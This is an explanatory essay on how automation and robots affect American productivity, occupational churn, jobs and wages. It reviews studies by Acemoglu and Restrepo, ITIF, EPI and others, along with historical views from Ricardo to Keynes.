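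A new technology can also lower measured productivity before it raises it. Suppose a company's 100 employees make 100 units a year. It assigns five of them to reorganizing the business around AI, and output drops to 95 units. Measured productivity falls by 5 percent, even though the five have built something valuable that the statistics don't count. If the reorganized company makes 115 units the next year, productivity jumps by 21 percent. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, call this pattern a "J curve" and think AI may follow it. The benefits of electricity took decades to appear. Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, but in the early 1920s only half of American factory capacity ran on electric power.

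Automation can also leave productivity unchanged. For example, a hospital might replace ten billing clerks with software, then need ten new people to appeal the claims that insurers' software rejects. It would have automated ten people's work but would still treat the same number of patients with the same number of employees.

### How economists measure occupational churn

If machines were replacing people quickly, we would expect some occupations to shrink fast while others grow. Economists add up these changes to measure churn. The table shows an invented economy with three occupations.

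| Occupation | Jobs at the start | Jobs ten years later | Share at the start | Share ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 40 | 36 | 40% | 30% |
| Factory work | 40 | 48 | 40% | 40% |
| Office work | 20 | 36 | 20% | 30% |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 100% | 100% |

Deming and colleagues measure churn by adding up the changes in employment shares, ignoring whether they are gains or losses. Farming lost 10 percentage points and office work gained 10, so churn is 20 points.

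Atkinson and Wu's ITIF study measures churn mainly by comparing the number of jobs in each occupation with the number it would have had if it had grown as fast as total employment. For example, if an economy starts with 40 farm jobs, 40 factory jobs and 20 office jobs, and total employment grows by 20 percent, the expected numbers are 48, 48 and 24. If farming ends up 12 jobs below its expected number, office work 12 above and factory work exactly at 48, the differences add up to 24. Dividing by the original 100 jobs gives churn of 24 percent.

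The two answers differ only because total employment grew. The second method always gives the first method's result multiplied by the growth factor of total employment, which is 1.2 in this example. This exaggerates churn in the nineteenth century, when the American labor force grew by more than 40 percent a decade. A churn rate of 50 percent from that period corresponds to a change in shares of about 36 points at most. The bias is much smaller for recent decades, when employment grew slowly.

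### What the two churn studies found

Atkinson and Wu used census data from 1850 to 2015. Because the list of occupations keeps changing, they ran the calculation twice, once with the 1950 categories and once with the 2010 categories.

| Period | Churn, 1950 categories | Churn, 2010 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1870 | over 50% per decade | – |
| 1920–1980 | over 25% per decade | 46% in the 1960s, the peak |
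| 1980–2000 | about 20% per decade | – |
| 2000–2010 | 14% | 18% |
| 2010–2015 | 6% | 10% |

Their headline figure, churn of around 10 percent in the latest 15 years, is roughly the average of 14 and 6 percent. But the 6 percent covers only the first half of the 2010s. If the second half had brought as much change in the same directions, churn for the decade would have been about 12 percent with the old categories and 20 percent with the new ones. Churn in the early 2010s was therefore well below its mid-century level, but it may have stopped falling.

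The high churn of the 1850s and 1860s is also a poor benchmark for automation, because settlers were opening up farmland in the West and the end of slavery was changing who owned farms and who worked on them for wages. The long move out of farming later contributed a lot of churn, including a third of the total in the first decade of the twentieth century, but farming has contributed less than 3 percent since the 1970s. Churn declined partly because the country had already finished mechanizing its largest occupation.

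Atkinson and Wu also tried to separate technology from other causes by judging, for each occupation, whether an innovation had created or eliminated the jobs. They attributed the 7,000 car-repair jobs that appeared in the 1910s to technology, but attributed the growth in car repair by mid-century to higher incomes and the spread of suburbs. They assumed that trade caused a quarter of the losses in manufacturing occupations in the 1980s and half in the 2000s.

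By this count, technology created about six jobs for every ten it eliminated between 2010 and 2015, the highest ratio since the 1950s. But the counting rules make a low ratio likely. They exclude car mechanics, whose number grew from almost none in 1910 to over 1.8 million in 2000, though most of those jobs would not exist without the car. Another researcher could reasonably have counted them.

The trade adjustment also has a strangely small effect. Assigning half of the manufacturing losses of the 2000s to trade raises the ratio for that decade only from 32 to 33 percent. This implies that factory jobs were a small part of the losses Atkinson and Wu had attributed to technology, even though millions of factory jobs disappeared that decade. Their total for churn is more reliable than the split by cause because it doesn't depend on any of these judgments.

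Deming and colleagues, who sorted jobs into 20 broad groups, similarly found that the mix of jobs changed less from 1990 to 2017 than in any other period since 1880. The mix changed most from 1940 to 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points and transportation's share fell from 15 to 8 percent as cars replaced railroads.

They then extended the data and found that churn was lower from 2010 to 2019 than in almost any decade since the 1880s, but higher from 2010 to 2022 than in any period since the 1970s. It was slightly higher still from 2010 to 2024.

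Those comparisons exaggerate the acceleration, because the mix of jobs can change more over a longer period. At a steady pace, churn would be a third higher over 12 years than over nine. Most of the other periods last ten years. Some of the remaining increase may come from the pandemic, and Deming and colleagues leave open whether the increase will last.

Their best evidence for a technological cause comes from retail. Between 2013 and 2023, the number of retail sales workers fell by 850,000 and their share of employment dropped from 7.5 to 5.7 percent. Productivity growth in retail reached 4 to 5 percent a year, about twice the average for all sectors. Fewer workers and fast productivity growth are what one would expect if online shops were replacing salespeople. The number of stockers and order fillers rose from 1.8 million to more than 2.8 million, so some of the work moved from shops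 to warehouses.

The share of workers in office and administrative jobs also fell faster, by 12 percent between 2002 and 2012 and by 22 percent between 2012 and 2022. Farming used to shrink at about that latter rate, but it once employed over 40 percent of workers. A 20 percent decline in a group that large moves 8 percent of the workforce, compared with only 2.4 percent for a group with 12 percent of workers.

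Churn can also lag behind automation. Otis developed the self-service elevator in the 1920s, yet the number of elevator operators kept growing, reaching 114,473 in 1950. The occupation didn't disappear until about 1990. Similarly, AI could change what people do in many office jobs for years before the census shows fewer people in them.

### Robot density in the United States and abroad

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, publishes the robot counts that most international comparisons use. IFR ranked the United States eighth in the world in 2024, with 307 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. Western Europe had 267. Interempresas, a Spanish trade publication, reports the federation's figures for 2025 in *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania*.

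| Country or region | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 818 | 873 |
| Germany | 449 | 469 |
| Japan | 446 | 452 |
| United States | 307 | 323 |
| European Union | 231 | 240 |
| China | 166 | 193 |
| World | 132 | 152 |

The United States stayed in eighth place in 2025. South Korea's drop probably reflects revised data, since neither the number of robots nor the size of its factory workforce would normally change by an eighth in one year.

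China's position changed far more. IFR ranked it third in the world for 2023, ahead of Germany, Japan and the United States, but 22nd for 2024. The ranking fell because the federation had started using a different count of Chinese workers.

In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, the newsletter writer ameliakmichael uses public figures to calculate that China had 167 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2023, rather than the 470 the federation reported. The federation counted 1.76 million robots, so its density implies a workforce of about 37 million. That is close to an official count that leaves out private and rural companies. China's 2023 economic census found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed people.

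The federation's new figure for China, 166 robots per 10,000 workers, is similar to the earlier one but describes 2024, when China had about 2 million robots. It implies a workforce of roughly 120 million, so the federation now seems to count the self-employed as well. Without them, China's density would have been about 190. The United States has a higher density whether or not they are included.

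### Adjusting for wages

American wages are much higher than Chinese ones, which gives American factories more reason to buy robots. ITIF therefore compares each country's robot density with the density expected from its wages.

ITIF's *Which Nations Really Lead in Industrial Robot Adoption?* starts from how long a robot takes to pay for itself. It assumes that a robot system costs $250,000 and replaces two operators on each of two shifts, though the factory keeps a tenth of the labor to run the machine. If each operator costs $50,000 a year, the system saves $180,000 a year and pays for itself in about 17 months. If each costs $15,000 a year, it takes more than four and a half years.

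ITIF's worked example for South Korea amounts to this formula:

expected density = world average density × (average payback time ÷ the country's payback time)

In 2017, the world average was 85 robots per 10,000 workers. Robots in South Korea paid for themselves in 41 percent of the average time, so the country was expected to have about 207 per 10,000 workers. It had 710, more than three times as many. The United States had 200 per 10,000 workers, 49 percent fewer than expected, and ranked 16th of 27 countries.

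ITIF's *Chinese Manufacturers Use 12 Times More Robots Than U.S. Manufacturers* repeated the exercise with data for 2021. The United States had 70 percent of its expected number of robots, and China had about eight times its expected number. The 12 in the title comes from comparing these two figures.

This calculation used the old count of Chinese workers, under which China had 322 robots per 10,000 workers, compared with 274 in the United States. If the recount lowers China's 2021 figure by as much as it lowered the 2023 one, China had only about 100, and its wage-adjusted lead over the United States shrinks from 12 times to about four. The lead could be somewhat larger if the workers missing from the old count earn less than the others, because a country with lower wages would be expected to have fewer robots.

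The recount also brings the United States closer to its expected density. Expected density depends on the world average, which fell from 162 in 2023 to 132 in 2024 because the recount added so many Chinese workers. A world average 19 percent lower would raise the United States from 70 percent of its expected density to about 86 percent. Most of the American shortfall in the 2021 ranking may therefore come from the undercount of Chinese workers.

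Another weakness of the method is that it assumes factories should have twice as many robots if wages double, whatever they make. In the 2017 ranking, Switzerland was 84 percent below its expected level and Brazil 83 percent below. Switzerland's gap is more likely due to its high wages, which make the expected number of robots implausibly large, than to manufacturers being that slow to adopt machinery. ITIF acknowledges that the car industry alone buys 30 to 60 percent of a country's robots, but it doesn't adjust for that.

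China is still automating quickly. IFR reports that Chinese factories installed 295,000 robots in 2024, 54 percent of the world's total. The United States installed 38,400 in 2025, up 12 percent, according to IFR's *U.S. Now Second-Largest Robotics Market, Following China* (2026). Relative to the size of the workforce, the numbers are much closer, at about 25 new robots per 10,000 factory workers in China and 30 in the United States.

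But many of the American robots replace old ones, so American density rose by only 16 in 2025 while China's rose by 27. If both densities kept rising at those rates, China would catch up in about 12 years. *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) quotes the president of the American robotics trade group A3, who also expects China to advance quickly despite the recount.

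### More robots with little productivity growth

Robot density and productivity are only loosely related, as American manufacturing shows. Density rose from 274 in 2021 to 323 in 2025, but BLS finds that manufacturing productivity has grown only 0.3 percent a year since the end of 2019. It grew 0.1 percent a year in the 12 years before that. Since 1987, growth has averaged 2.0 percent a year.

One reason is that there are still few robots. Density rose by 49 robots per 10,000 workers in four years. If each new robot did the work of 3.6 people, as ITIF's payback calculation assumes, the additional robots would have saved the labor of 176 workers in every 10,000, which is 1.8 percent in four years, or about 0.4 percent a year. Problems elsewhere in manufacturing could have outweighed savings of that size.

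Many manufacturers also see no use for robots. ITIF's *I Haven't Worked in Industry, But I'm Right About America's Robot Problem* cites a 2023 government survey in which 55 percent of manufacturers called robots "not applicable" to their business and another 21 percent didn't know whether they were. Only 14 percent thought robots were applicable but didn't use them. ITIF considers this a failure of management and blames investors who reward companies for owning few assets. Some manufacturers may be wrong, but a shop that makes small batches of many different parts may be right that reprogramming a robot for each batch would cost more than it would save. The survey can't show how many companies are in each position.

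### Container ports

Robot counts leave out most automation outside factories, including the driverless vehicles and automated cranes that move containers at some ports. In June 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association, the dockworkers' union on the East and Gulf coasts, broke off contract talks over a gate in Mobile, Alabama, that checked in trucks without a union worker. On October 1 about 45,000 dockworkers went on strike from Maine to Texas. After three days, they agreed to return to work when employers offered raises of about 62 percent over six years, and the two sides put off the question of automation.

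The union had demanded a ban on all automation but got less. Its contract, which members ratified in February 2025 and which runs until 2030, keeps an earlier ban on fully automated equipment, meaning machines that work without human involvement. Employers can still introduce semi-automated cranes and other technology if they follow an agreed process and protect union jobs.

How much harm these restrictions do depends on how much automation would improve the ports. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded in *Container Port Automation* (2021) that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. *The Future of Automated Ports* (2018), by the consulting firm McKinsey, reported that port operators expected automation to cut operating costs by 25 to 55 percent and raise productivity by 10 to 35 percent. In practice, operating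 costs fell by 15 to 35 percent and productivity fell by 7 to 15 percent.

Port operators usually measure productivity differently from economists, by how many containers a crane moves in an hour or how quickly a ship can leave. Suppose 100 dockworkers move 1,000 containers a day, and after automation 50 dockworkers move 900. The port moves 10 percent fewer containers, but output per worker has risen by 80 percent, from 10 containers a day to 18. Whether the investment was worthwhile depends on what the machines cost. If they cost nearly as much as the 50 workers they replaced, this is so-so automation, and customers also wait longer for their goods.

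Evidence from the West Coast is more favorable. A 2022 study by Michael Nacht and Larry Henry, which the employers' association paid for, found that two automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach moved more cargo per acre than their neighbors. Dockworkers' total hours also grew faster there. But the terminals may have attracted some of that cargo from nearby competitors, which would make the gain for the whole port smaller.

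West Coast employers have had a contractual right to automate since 2008, but they have automated only a few terminals, so union restrictions can't be the only reason American ports automate slowly. Automated terminals are expensive to build, and operators who doubt that the savings will cover the cost have a good reason to wait.

### Displacement and new tasks since 1947

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo instead looked at how much of each industry's income went to workers, since displacement lowers that share and new tasks raise it. Changes in wages and in the cost of capital also affect the share, so they estimated and removed those effects.

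Suppose that, after these corrections, labor's share falls from 60 to 57 percent in one industry over five years and rises from 50 to 51 percent in another. The 5 percent decline in the first industry's labor share counts toward displacement, and the 2 percent increase in the second's counts toward new tasks. If the two industries have equal payrolls, displacement has lowered labor demand by 2.5 percent and new tasks have raised it by 1 percent.

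The table gives their estimates of how each effect changed the demand for labor in the American economy, in percent a year.

| Effect on the demand for labor | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| New tasks | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Displacement and new tasks combined | −0.01 | −0.35 |
| Productivity | +2.4 | +1.5 |

From 1947 to 1987, new tasks almost exactly made up for displacement. Over the next 30 years, displacement was nearly 50 percent faster and new tasks arrived about 25 percent more slowly. This shortfall lowered labor demand by about 10 percent over the period.

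These estimates support both sides of the argument about automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo emphasize the change in tasks, which slowed the growth of labor demand by 0.34 percentage points a year. But slower productivity growth reduced it by 0.9 points, more than twice as much. Someone with Furman's view could accept the whole table and still conclude that workers' bigger problem was too little productivity growth.

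The method can understate or overstate the pace of displacement. If an industry automates some tasks while creating others, the table shows only the net effect, so the true amounts of both could be larger. But labor's share can also fall because an employer breaks a union or raises its prices, and the method would count that as displacement. EPI's explanation for weak pay and Acemoglu and Restrepo's could therefore fit the same data. Acemoglu and Restrepo found larger falls in labor's share in industries that had adopted more robots or had more routine jobs, which supports their explanation.

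Displacement can speed up while productivity growth slows, because automation is only one source of productivity growth. Others include new tasks, better education, better management and better machines for work that is already automated. Suppose, using the table's totals but an invented split, that before 1987 automation added 0.4 percentage points a year, new tasks 0.6 and everything else 1.4, for a total of 2.4. If automation then added 0.5, new tasks 0.4 and everything else 0.6, the total would fall by more than a third, to 1.5, even though automation had sped up. If each newly automated task also saved less than earlier ones had, displacement could speed up even more without raising productivity growth.

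Low occupational churn is also consistent with this account. Labor's share of an industry's income can fall while the industry's mix of occupations barely changes, for instance if software takes over part of everyone's job and pay grows more slowly than output.

The estimates end in 2017, but labor's share has continued to fall. According to BLS, workers received 52.7 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947. Over the preceding year, output per hour rose 2.4 percent, while hourly pay rose only 0.7 percent after inflation. Automation may not be the main reason. At nonfinancial corporations, profit per unit of output rose 18.7 percent that year while labor costs per unit fell only 0.8 percent, so most of the additional profit must have come from higher prices or savings on something other than labor.

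## What robots and computers did to American jobs and wages

Labor's share of income can fall for many reasons, so economists often study industrial robots to isolate the effects of automation. A welding robot clearly does work that a person used to do, and the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counts robots by industry and country.

### How "Robots and Jobs" compared local labor markets

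The best-known American study is Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020), which compares 722 commuting zones, roughly the areas within which people both live and work. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated exposure from the mix of local industries:

exposure to robots = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per 1,000 workers in that industry)

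Suppose the car industry adds 50 robots per 1,000 workers and other industries add none. A zone where car plants provide 10 percent of the jobs has an exposure of 5 robots per 1,000 workers, and a zone where they provide 1 percent has an exposure of 0.5. (The actual measure leaves out robots that an industry would have added simply because it was growing.)

American companies may buy robots for reasons that also affect jobs directly, such as a union winning higher wages. To isolate the effect of robots, Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot adoption in five European countries that were ahead of the United States, along with each industry's share of local employment in 1970. If Swedish and American carmakers both install robots, the likely reason is that robots have improved.

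This method would still give misleading results if something else had hurt the same industries on both continents. But the exposed zones had shown similar trends to other zones from 1970 to 1990, before most robots arrived. The results also held when Acemoglu and Restrepo left out Detroit or controlled for Chinese imports.

Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per 1,000 workers reduced the share of a commuting zone's population with a job by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77 percent, compared with zones that had no exposure. That is about six jobs lost per robot. Only about a third of the lost jobs were in manufacturing. Most of the rest were in businesses such as shops and construction firms, which lost customers when factory workers lost income. About three-quarters of the people who no longer had jobs had stopped looking for one, so the unemployment rate did not include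 them.

### From local losses to a national total

American companies added about 120,000 robots in this period, or one per 1,000 workers. The table compares Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimates with what the local estimates would imply for the whole country.

| Effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers | Local estimate | National estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population with a job | −0.39 points | −0.20 points |
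| Wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Jobs lost per robot | about 6 | 3.3 |
| Total jobs lost | 756,000 | 400,000 |

The national effect is smaller because a comparison between zones misses benefits that reach every zone. If robots in Detroit make cars cheaper, buyers in Omaha have more money for other things, and shareholders across the country receive some of the profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated these gains with a model in which a robot does the work of three people and cuts costs by 30 percent. They advise more caution about the national figures than the local ones.

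If one robot per 1,000 workers comes to 120,000 robots, there were about 120 million workers. A loss of 400,000 jobs over more than a decade is therefore about one job in 300. When the data are extended to 2014, the number of added robots rises to 180,000, but the number of lost jobs rises only to 420,000.

### The Economic Policy Institute's critique

In the Economic Policy Institute's *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, Mishel and Bivens responded to a 2017 draft of Acemoglu and Restrepo's study. The draft had estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the national employment rate by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points. Mishel and Bivens thought the local estimates were of high quality but that newspapers had exaggerated what they meant for the country.

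Even the draft's highest estimate, 670,000 jobs lost over 17 years, came to only about 40,000 a year, or about 2 percent of the jobs the country was adding each year. The published estimate of 400,000 comes to about 24,000 a year. By the draft's estimates, trade with China eliminated three times as many jobs as robots did. Acemoglu and Restrepo put the ratio at 2.5 in the published version.

Mishel and Bivens also objected that the national model assumes full employment in both 1990 and 2007, which rules out weak spending as a cause of job losses. They objected, too, to its assumption that employers have no power over pay. They acknowledged that dropping these assumptions could make robots look worse, for example if robots shift income toward wealthy people, who save more of it. In that case, they would want the government to raise spending.

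Mishel and Bivens's most interesting objection is that investment in computers and other information technology is also automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo had measured each zone's exposure to this investment too, and found no harm to employment and somewhat faster wage growth. Because this investment is probably far larger than investment in robots, Mishel and Bivens conclude that automation as a whole has been good for workers.

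Acemoglu and Restrepo interpret the same result as support for their theory. In their model, machines hurt workers only by taking over tasks, and they classify computers in general as a technology that doesn't do this.

Statistics on computer investment combine software that replaces workers, such as programs that process invoices in place of clerks, with software that helps workers, such as design programs for engineers. The result from these statistics is good evidence against the claim that computers as a whole reduced employment. But it can't show that the software that replaced clerks was harmless, because software that helped other workers could have offset the harm.

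### Did robots start creating jobs?

A more recent study, *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs* (Chung and Lee, 2023), covers the same 722 zones from 2005 to 2016. It finds that robots reduced local employment in the earlier years but increased it in the later ones. ITIF (2023) highlights the study's estimate that each robot installed in the later years added 13 to 16 jobs.

Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, used a similar method for 2004 to 2016. They found employment losses in exposed zones early in the period, almost no effect around 2010 and gains afterward. Over the whole period, employment in those zones did not decline.

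Robots may not have created all these jobs. Carmakers installed 81 percent of new American robots between 2004 and 2016, and they were also rehiring after the 2008–2009 recession. A zone with many car plants would therefore have gained both robots and workers even if the robots had created no jobs. Chung and Lee found that the car industry was the main source of the reversal.

Altindag and colleagues calculate that their 19 industries provide only about as much independent evidence as two would, because the car industry dominates the data. Their main finding, that robots reduced applications for disability benefits, holds after controlling for changes in local car employment. This makes their employment results somewhat more credible, but it doesn't test them directly.

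Workers who keep their jobs can also lose earnings. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, used more than 18 million résumés to estimate how much workers in each occupation and place could expect to earn over their careers. One more robot per 1,000 workers reduced expected lifetime earnings by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360. Lower wages accounted for two-thirds of the loss. The rest came from fewer moves into better-paid occupations, such as from production work into management.

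College graduates lost about as much as other workers, and people with 6 to 20 years of experience lost the most. These losses could continue after local employment recovered, and studies that count jobs would miss them.

### Why companies that buy robots grow

Company-level studies usually find that businesses that buy robots hire more people. *Robots and Work* (Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun, 2025) finds that employment at American factories that adopted robots between 2010 and 2022 rose about 15 percent relative to similar factories that didn't. Factories without robots lost workers, apparently because adopters took business from them. Studies of France and Spain also find that adopters grow at their competitors' expense.

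Suppose an industry has 1,000 workers, 200 at companies that buy robots and 800 at their rivals. The companies with robots lower their prices and grow by 15 percent, adding 30 jobs, while their rivals shrink by 5 percent and lose 40. A study comparing the two groups will find that robots are associated with faster job growth, even though the industry has lost 10 jobs.

If the whole industry is in one region, shops there might lose another 5 jobs, so a regional study would find a loss of 15. Cheaper products might then create 12 jobs in other regions, leaving a national loss of 3. All these results could be correct, but only the national figure shows whether robots reduced total employment.

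Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, used Dutch import data for 2009 to 2020 to identify companies that bought robots. Compared with similar companies, the buyers' output rose by about 15 percent and their total working hours by 4 percent, while labor's share of their income fell by about 5 percentage points.

After a company adopted robots, wages fell by 5.4 percent for workers whose tasks robots could do, such as routine blue-collar work, and rose by 3.4 percent for the company's other workers. Part of this gap was because companies that bought robots already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots couldn't do. When Acemoglu and colleagues followed the same workers over time, the loss shrank to 1 percent and the gain to 1.5 percent.

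### Evidence from other countries

The estimate of robots' contribution to growth that Furman cited comes from Graetz and Michaels, who compared industries across countries by the share of jobs that involved tasks robots could do, such as welding or painting. They also found that robots raised average wages but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers. Their results may be more favorable than those from comparisons of American cities partly because their method captures more of the gains from cheaper production.

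In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots eliminated manufacturing jobs, but that growth in business services offset the losses in the same local areas. Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, so the number of robots alone can't explain why American communities suffered more. The difference is consistent with EPI's view that institutions matter, although Germany also had different industries and export markets.

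### How much wage inequality did automation cause?

Robots are too rare to explain most of the growth in American wage inequality, so Acemoglu and Restrepo also studied automation more broadly. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), they attribute 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the wage structure since 1980 to workers losing tasks to machines.

They divided American workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex. They estimated how many tasks each group had lost to automation, using how far labor's share of income had fallen in the industries where its members worked and how many of them did routine jobs there. If automation cuts labor's share in car manufacturing but not in health care, male assembly workers without degrees lose many tasks and nurses lose almost none. Wages grew more slowly in groups that lost more tasks, and these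 losses account statistically for 50 to 70 percent of the differences in wage growth between groups.

This percentage concerns differences between groups in how their average pay changed. If one group's pay rises by 10 percent and another's falls by 5 percent, the method tries to explain the 15-point gap. It doesn't show what would have happened to overall average pay without automation. It also leaves out inequality within each group, such as the gap between a chief executive and a middle manager of the same age and education.

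The result also depends on how much of the fall in labor's share was due to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo counted only the part of the decline associated with robots, specialized machinery and software, and they controlled for falling union membership. The relationship persisted, so the decline in union membership doesn't fully explain it. But workers can also lose bargaining power without leaving a union, which is harder to measure.

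In a report for the Economic Policy Institute, Mishel and Bivens blame wage inequality on lost bargaining power rather than automation. They argue that most wage inequality is between people in the same occupation, so shifts of jobs between occupations can't explain it. This argument is strong against theories in which machines simply eliminate middle-wage occupations, but weaker against Acemoglu and Restrepo's, because software can take over part of a job and reduce some workers' pay without eliminating the occupation.

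Mishel and Bivens also argue that automation was fast when pay was growing well and slow when it wasn't. The table shows their figures for growth in capital and computer technology, in percent a year.

| Period | Typical workers' pay | All capital | Computer hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | Grew strongly | 3.9 | 10.6 | – |
| 1973–1995 | Stagnated | 3.8 | 12.9 | 16.4 |
| 1995–2002 | Grew strongly | 5.1 | 15.6 | 16.3 |
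| 2002–2007 | Stagnated | 2.9 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| 2007–2016 | Stagnated | 1.7 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

Their argument fits the late 1990s and the years after 2002 well. It doesn't fit 1973 to 1995, because hardware grew faster then than during the postwar boom, and software grew as fast as in the late 1990s. Computers could therefore have contributed to the rise in inequality that began around 1980.

It may be impossible to divide the blame neatly between automation and institutions, because institutions also affect how much firms automate. Research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others links higher minimum wages to the use of robots in manufacturing (reported in Fortune, 2026). After Germany introduced a minimum wage in 2015, factories with many workers in simple, routine jobs were the most likely to respond by buying robots.

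### Trade and automation in manufacturing

Acemoglu and Restrepo could separate the effects of robots from those of Chinese imports because the two mostly affected different industries. Robots spread through car, plastics and metal-products factories, where output was growing. Imports hit industries such as textiles, which bought few robots.

Their estimates suggest that robots caused only a small part of the decline in factory employment. The local estimate for 1990 to 2014, applied to the whole country, implies that robots reduced employment by 720,000 jobs. If about a third of those were in manufacturing, robots eliminated roughly 260,000 factory jobs. Manufacturing employment fell by 5 million between 2000 and 2016, according to City Journal. The periods don't match exactly, but robots would account for about 5 percent of the decline.

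Ball State's figure of 88 percent is so much higher because it counts every source of productivity growth as automation. The true share for all automation is probably between the two figures, since factories also automated with computer-controlled machine tools and other equipment that IFR doesn't count as robots.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that Chinese imports lowered the share of people with jobs by about 1 percentage point in the average commuting zone. In a population of about 200 million, that would be 2 million jobs across all industries, compared with 756,000 for robots by the same method. Both totals probably overstate the national losses, because cheaper imports and cheaper production both leave customers with more money to spend elsewhere.

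The timing also suggests that trade mattered more, since factory employment collapsed after 2000, just as Chinese imports surged. In the published study, the number of robots per 1,000 workers rose from about 0.4 in the early 1990s to 0.7 in 2000, then doubled to 1.4 by the late 2000s. Mishel and Bivens say robot use grew at the same pace in both decades, but it grew faster in the 2000s, so robots fit the timing of the job losses better than they thought. The stronger argument against blaming robots is that there were too few of them to explain the losses.

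The measurement problem that Houseman found in computer production makes it even harder to divide the losses between trade and automation. Suppose the measured output of computers and electronics, about 13 percent of manufacturing, grows by 20 percent a year because chips keep getting faster, while the output of all other factories grows by 0.5 percent. Total manufacturing output then appears to grow by about 3 percent a year.

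Most factories are producing hardly any more than before, and imports may be the reason. But when total manufacturing output rises while employment falls, it looks as though machines are helping a thriving industry produce more with fewer people. This problem affects estimates based on total output much more than Acemoglu and Restrepo's, which compare places with different numbers of robots.

### Harm to workers and the right amount of automation

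A machine can put some people out of work and still benefit the country. Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimates include both gains and losses, so we can roughly compare the two. Out of every $100 of national income, workers initially receive about $67 and owners of capital receive the other $33. If wages fall by 0.42 percent and employment by about 0.33 percent, workers lose 50 cents. In the model, capital owners' income rises by 1.87 percent, or 62 cents.

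By this calculation, robots made the country 12 cents richer for every $100 of income while making workers as a group poorer. Whether the robots were worth buying depends on how much weight someone gives to workers' losses relative to total income, especially if the winners don't compensate the losers. One of the two economists told MIT Sloan that their findings don't "mean we should be opposed to robots."

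Evidence that robots create jobs wouldn't prove that there is too little automation either. A subsidized robot might help one factory take customers from another and hire people, even though the robot costs more than it saves.

Robots can also bring benefits that the firms buying them don't receive. Altindag and colleagues estimate that one more robot per 1,000 workers reduced annual applications for disability benefits by about 8 per 100,000 working-age people. The largest drop was among people aged 55 to 64, whose employment also rose. Robots may have taken over some of the heavy and dangerous work that had been injuring people or forcing them to retire.

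The avoided disability and Medicare costs are worth an estimated $17,000 or so a year for each robot, with a plausible range of $5,400 to $27,900. That is large relative to a robot's price of roughly $44,000 to $88,000 before installation, and most of the benefit goes to the government rather than to the company that buys the robot. A robot tax based on the harm to displaced workers would have to be lower to account for this benefit. But the estimate comes mostly from car manufacturing between 2004 and 2016, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots had increased disability benefit use in the years before 2007.

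## Past predictions of technological unemployment

Industrial robots eliminated some American jobs, but far fewer than people have long expected machines to eliminate. According to Chicago Booth Review, Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she feared it would reduce her subjects to beggars. Economists call this danger technological unemployment, which occurs when machines replace labor faster than new work appears.

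Only some of the best-known warnings of technological unemployment predicted that total employment would fall. Others concerned a single trade, or what machines would be able to do. Writers nevertheless often treat such warnings as failed forecasts.

### The Luddites, Ricardo and Keynes

The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, were defending their own trades. They complained about low pay and shoddy goods as well as lost work. New jobs in other trades decades later did little to help a weaver whose skill had lost its value. The economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker grew in the first half of the nineteenth century while real wages stagnated.

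David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, at first thought that machinery benefited everyone. If machines let each worker make four times as many stockings but people bought only twice as many, half the stocking makers would lose their jobs. Ricardo expected employers to use the money they saved to hire those workers to make something else.

Ricardo withdrew this argument in a chapter he added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. He imagined an employer who spends £13,000 a year on wages and whose workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000. The employer consumes £2,000 and has £13,000 left for the next year's wages. One year he has half his workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 of necessities. He still consumes £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for wages. He is as rich as before, but he can now employ fewer than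 half as many people.

Ricardo claimed only that this could happen. He thought that inventions usually spread gradually, and that cheaper goods would allow owners to save more and eventually hire more workers. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because he thought investors would then take their money abroad. Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), accepted that machinery could lower wages, but only in two cases. One was Ricardo's, in which people build machines instead of producing what workers consume. In the other, a machine uses up more of those goods than it produces. Ricardo had described a similar case, in which a farmer feeds horses the food that had supported 50 men.

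John Maynard Keynes popularized the term "technological unemployment" during the Great Depression, but considered such unemployment "a temporary phase of maladjustment." His essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a century, and suggested that people might then share the remaining work through a 15-hour week. He assumed there would be no major wars or large increase in population, but both soon occurred.

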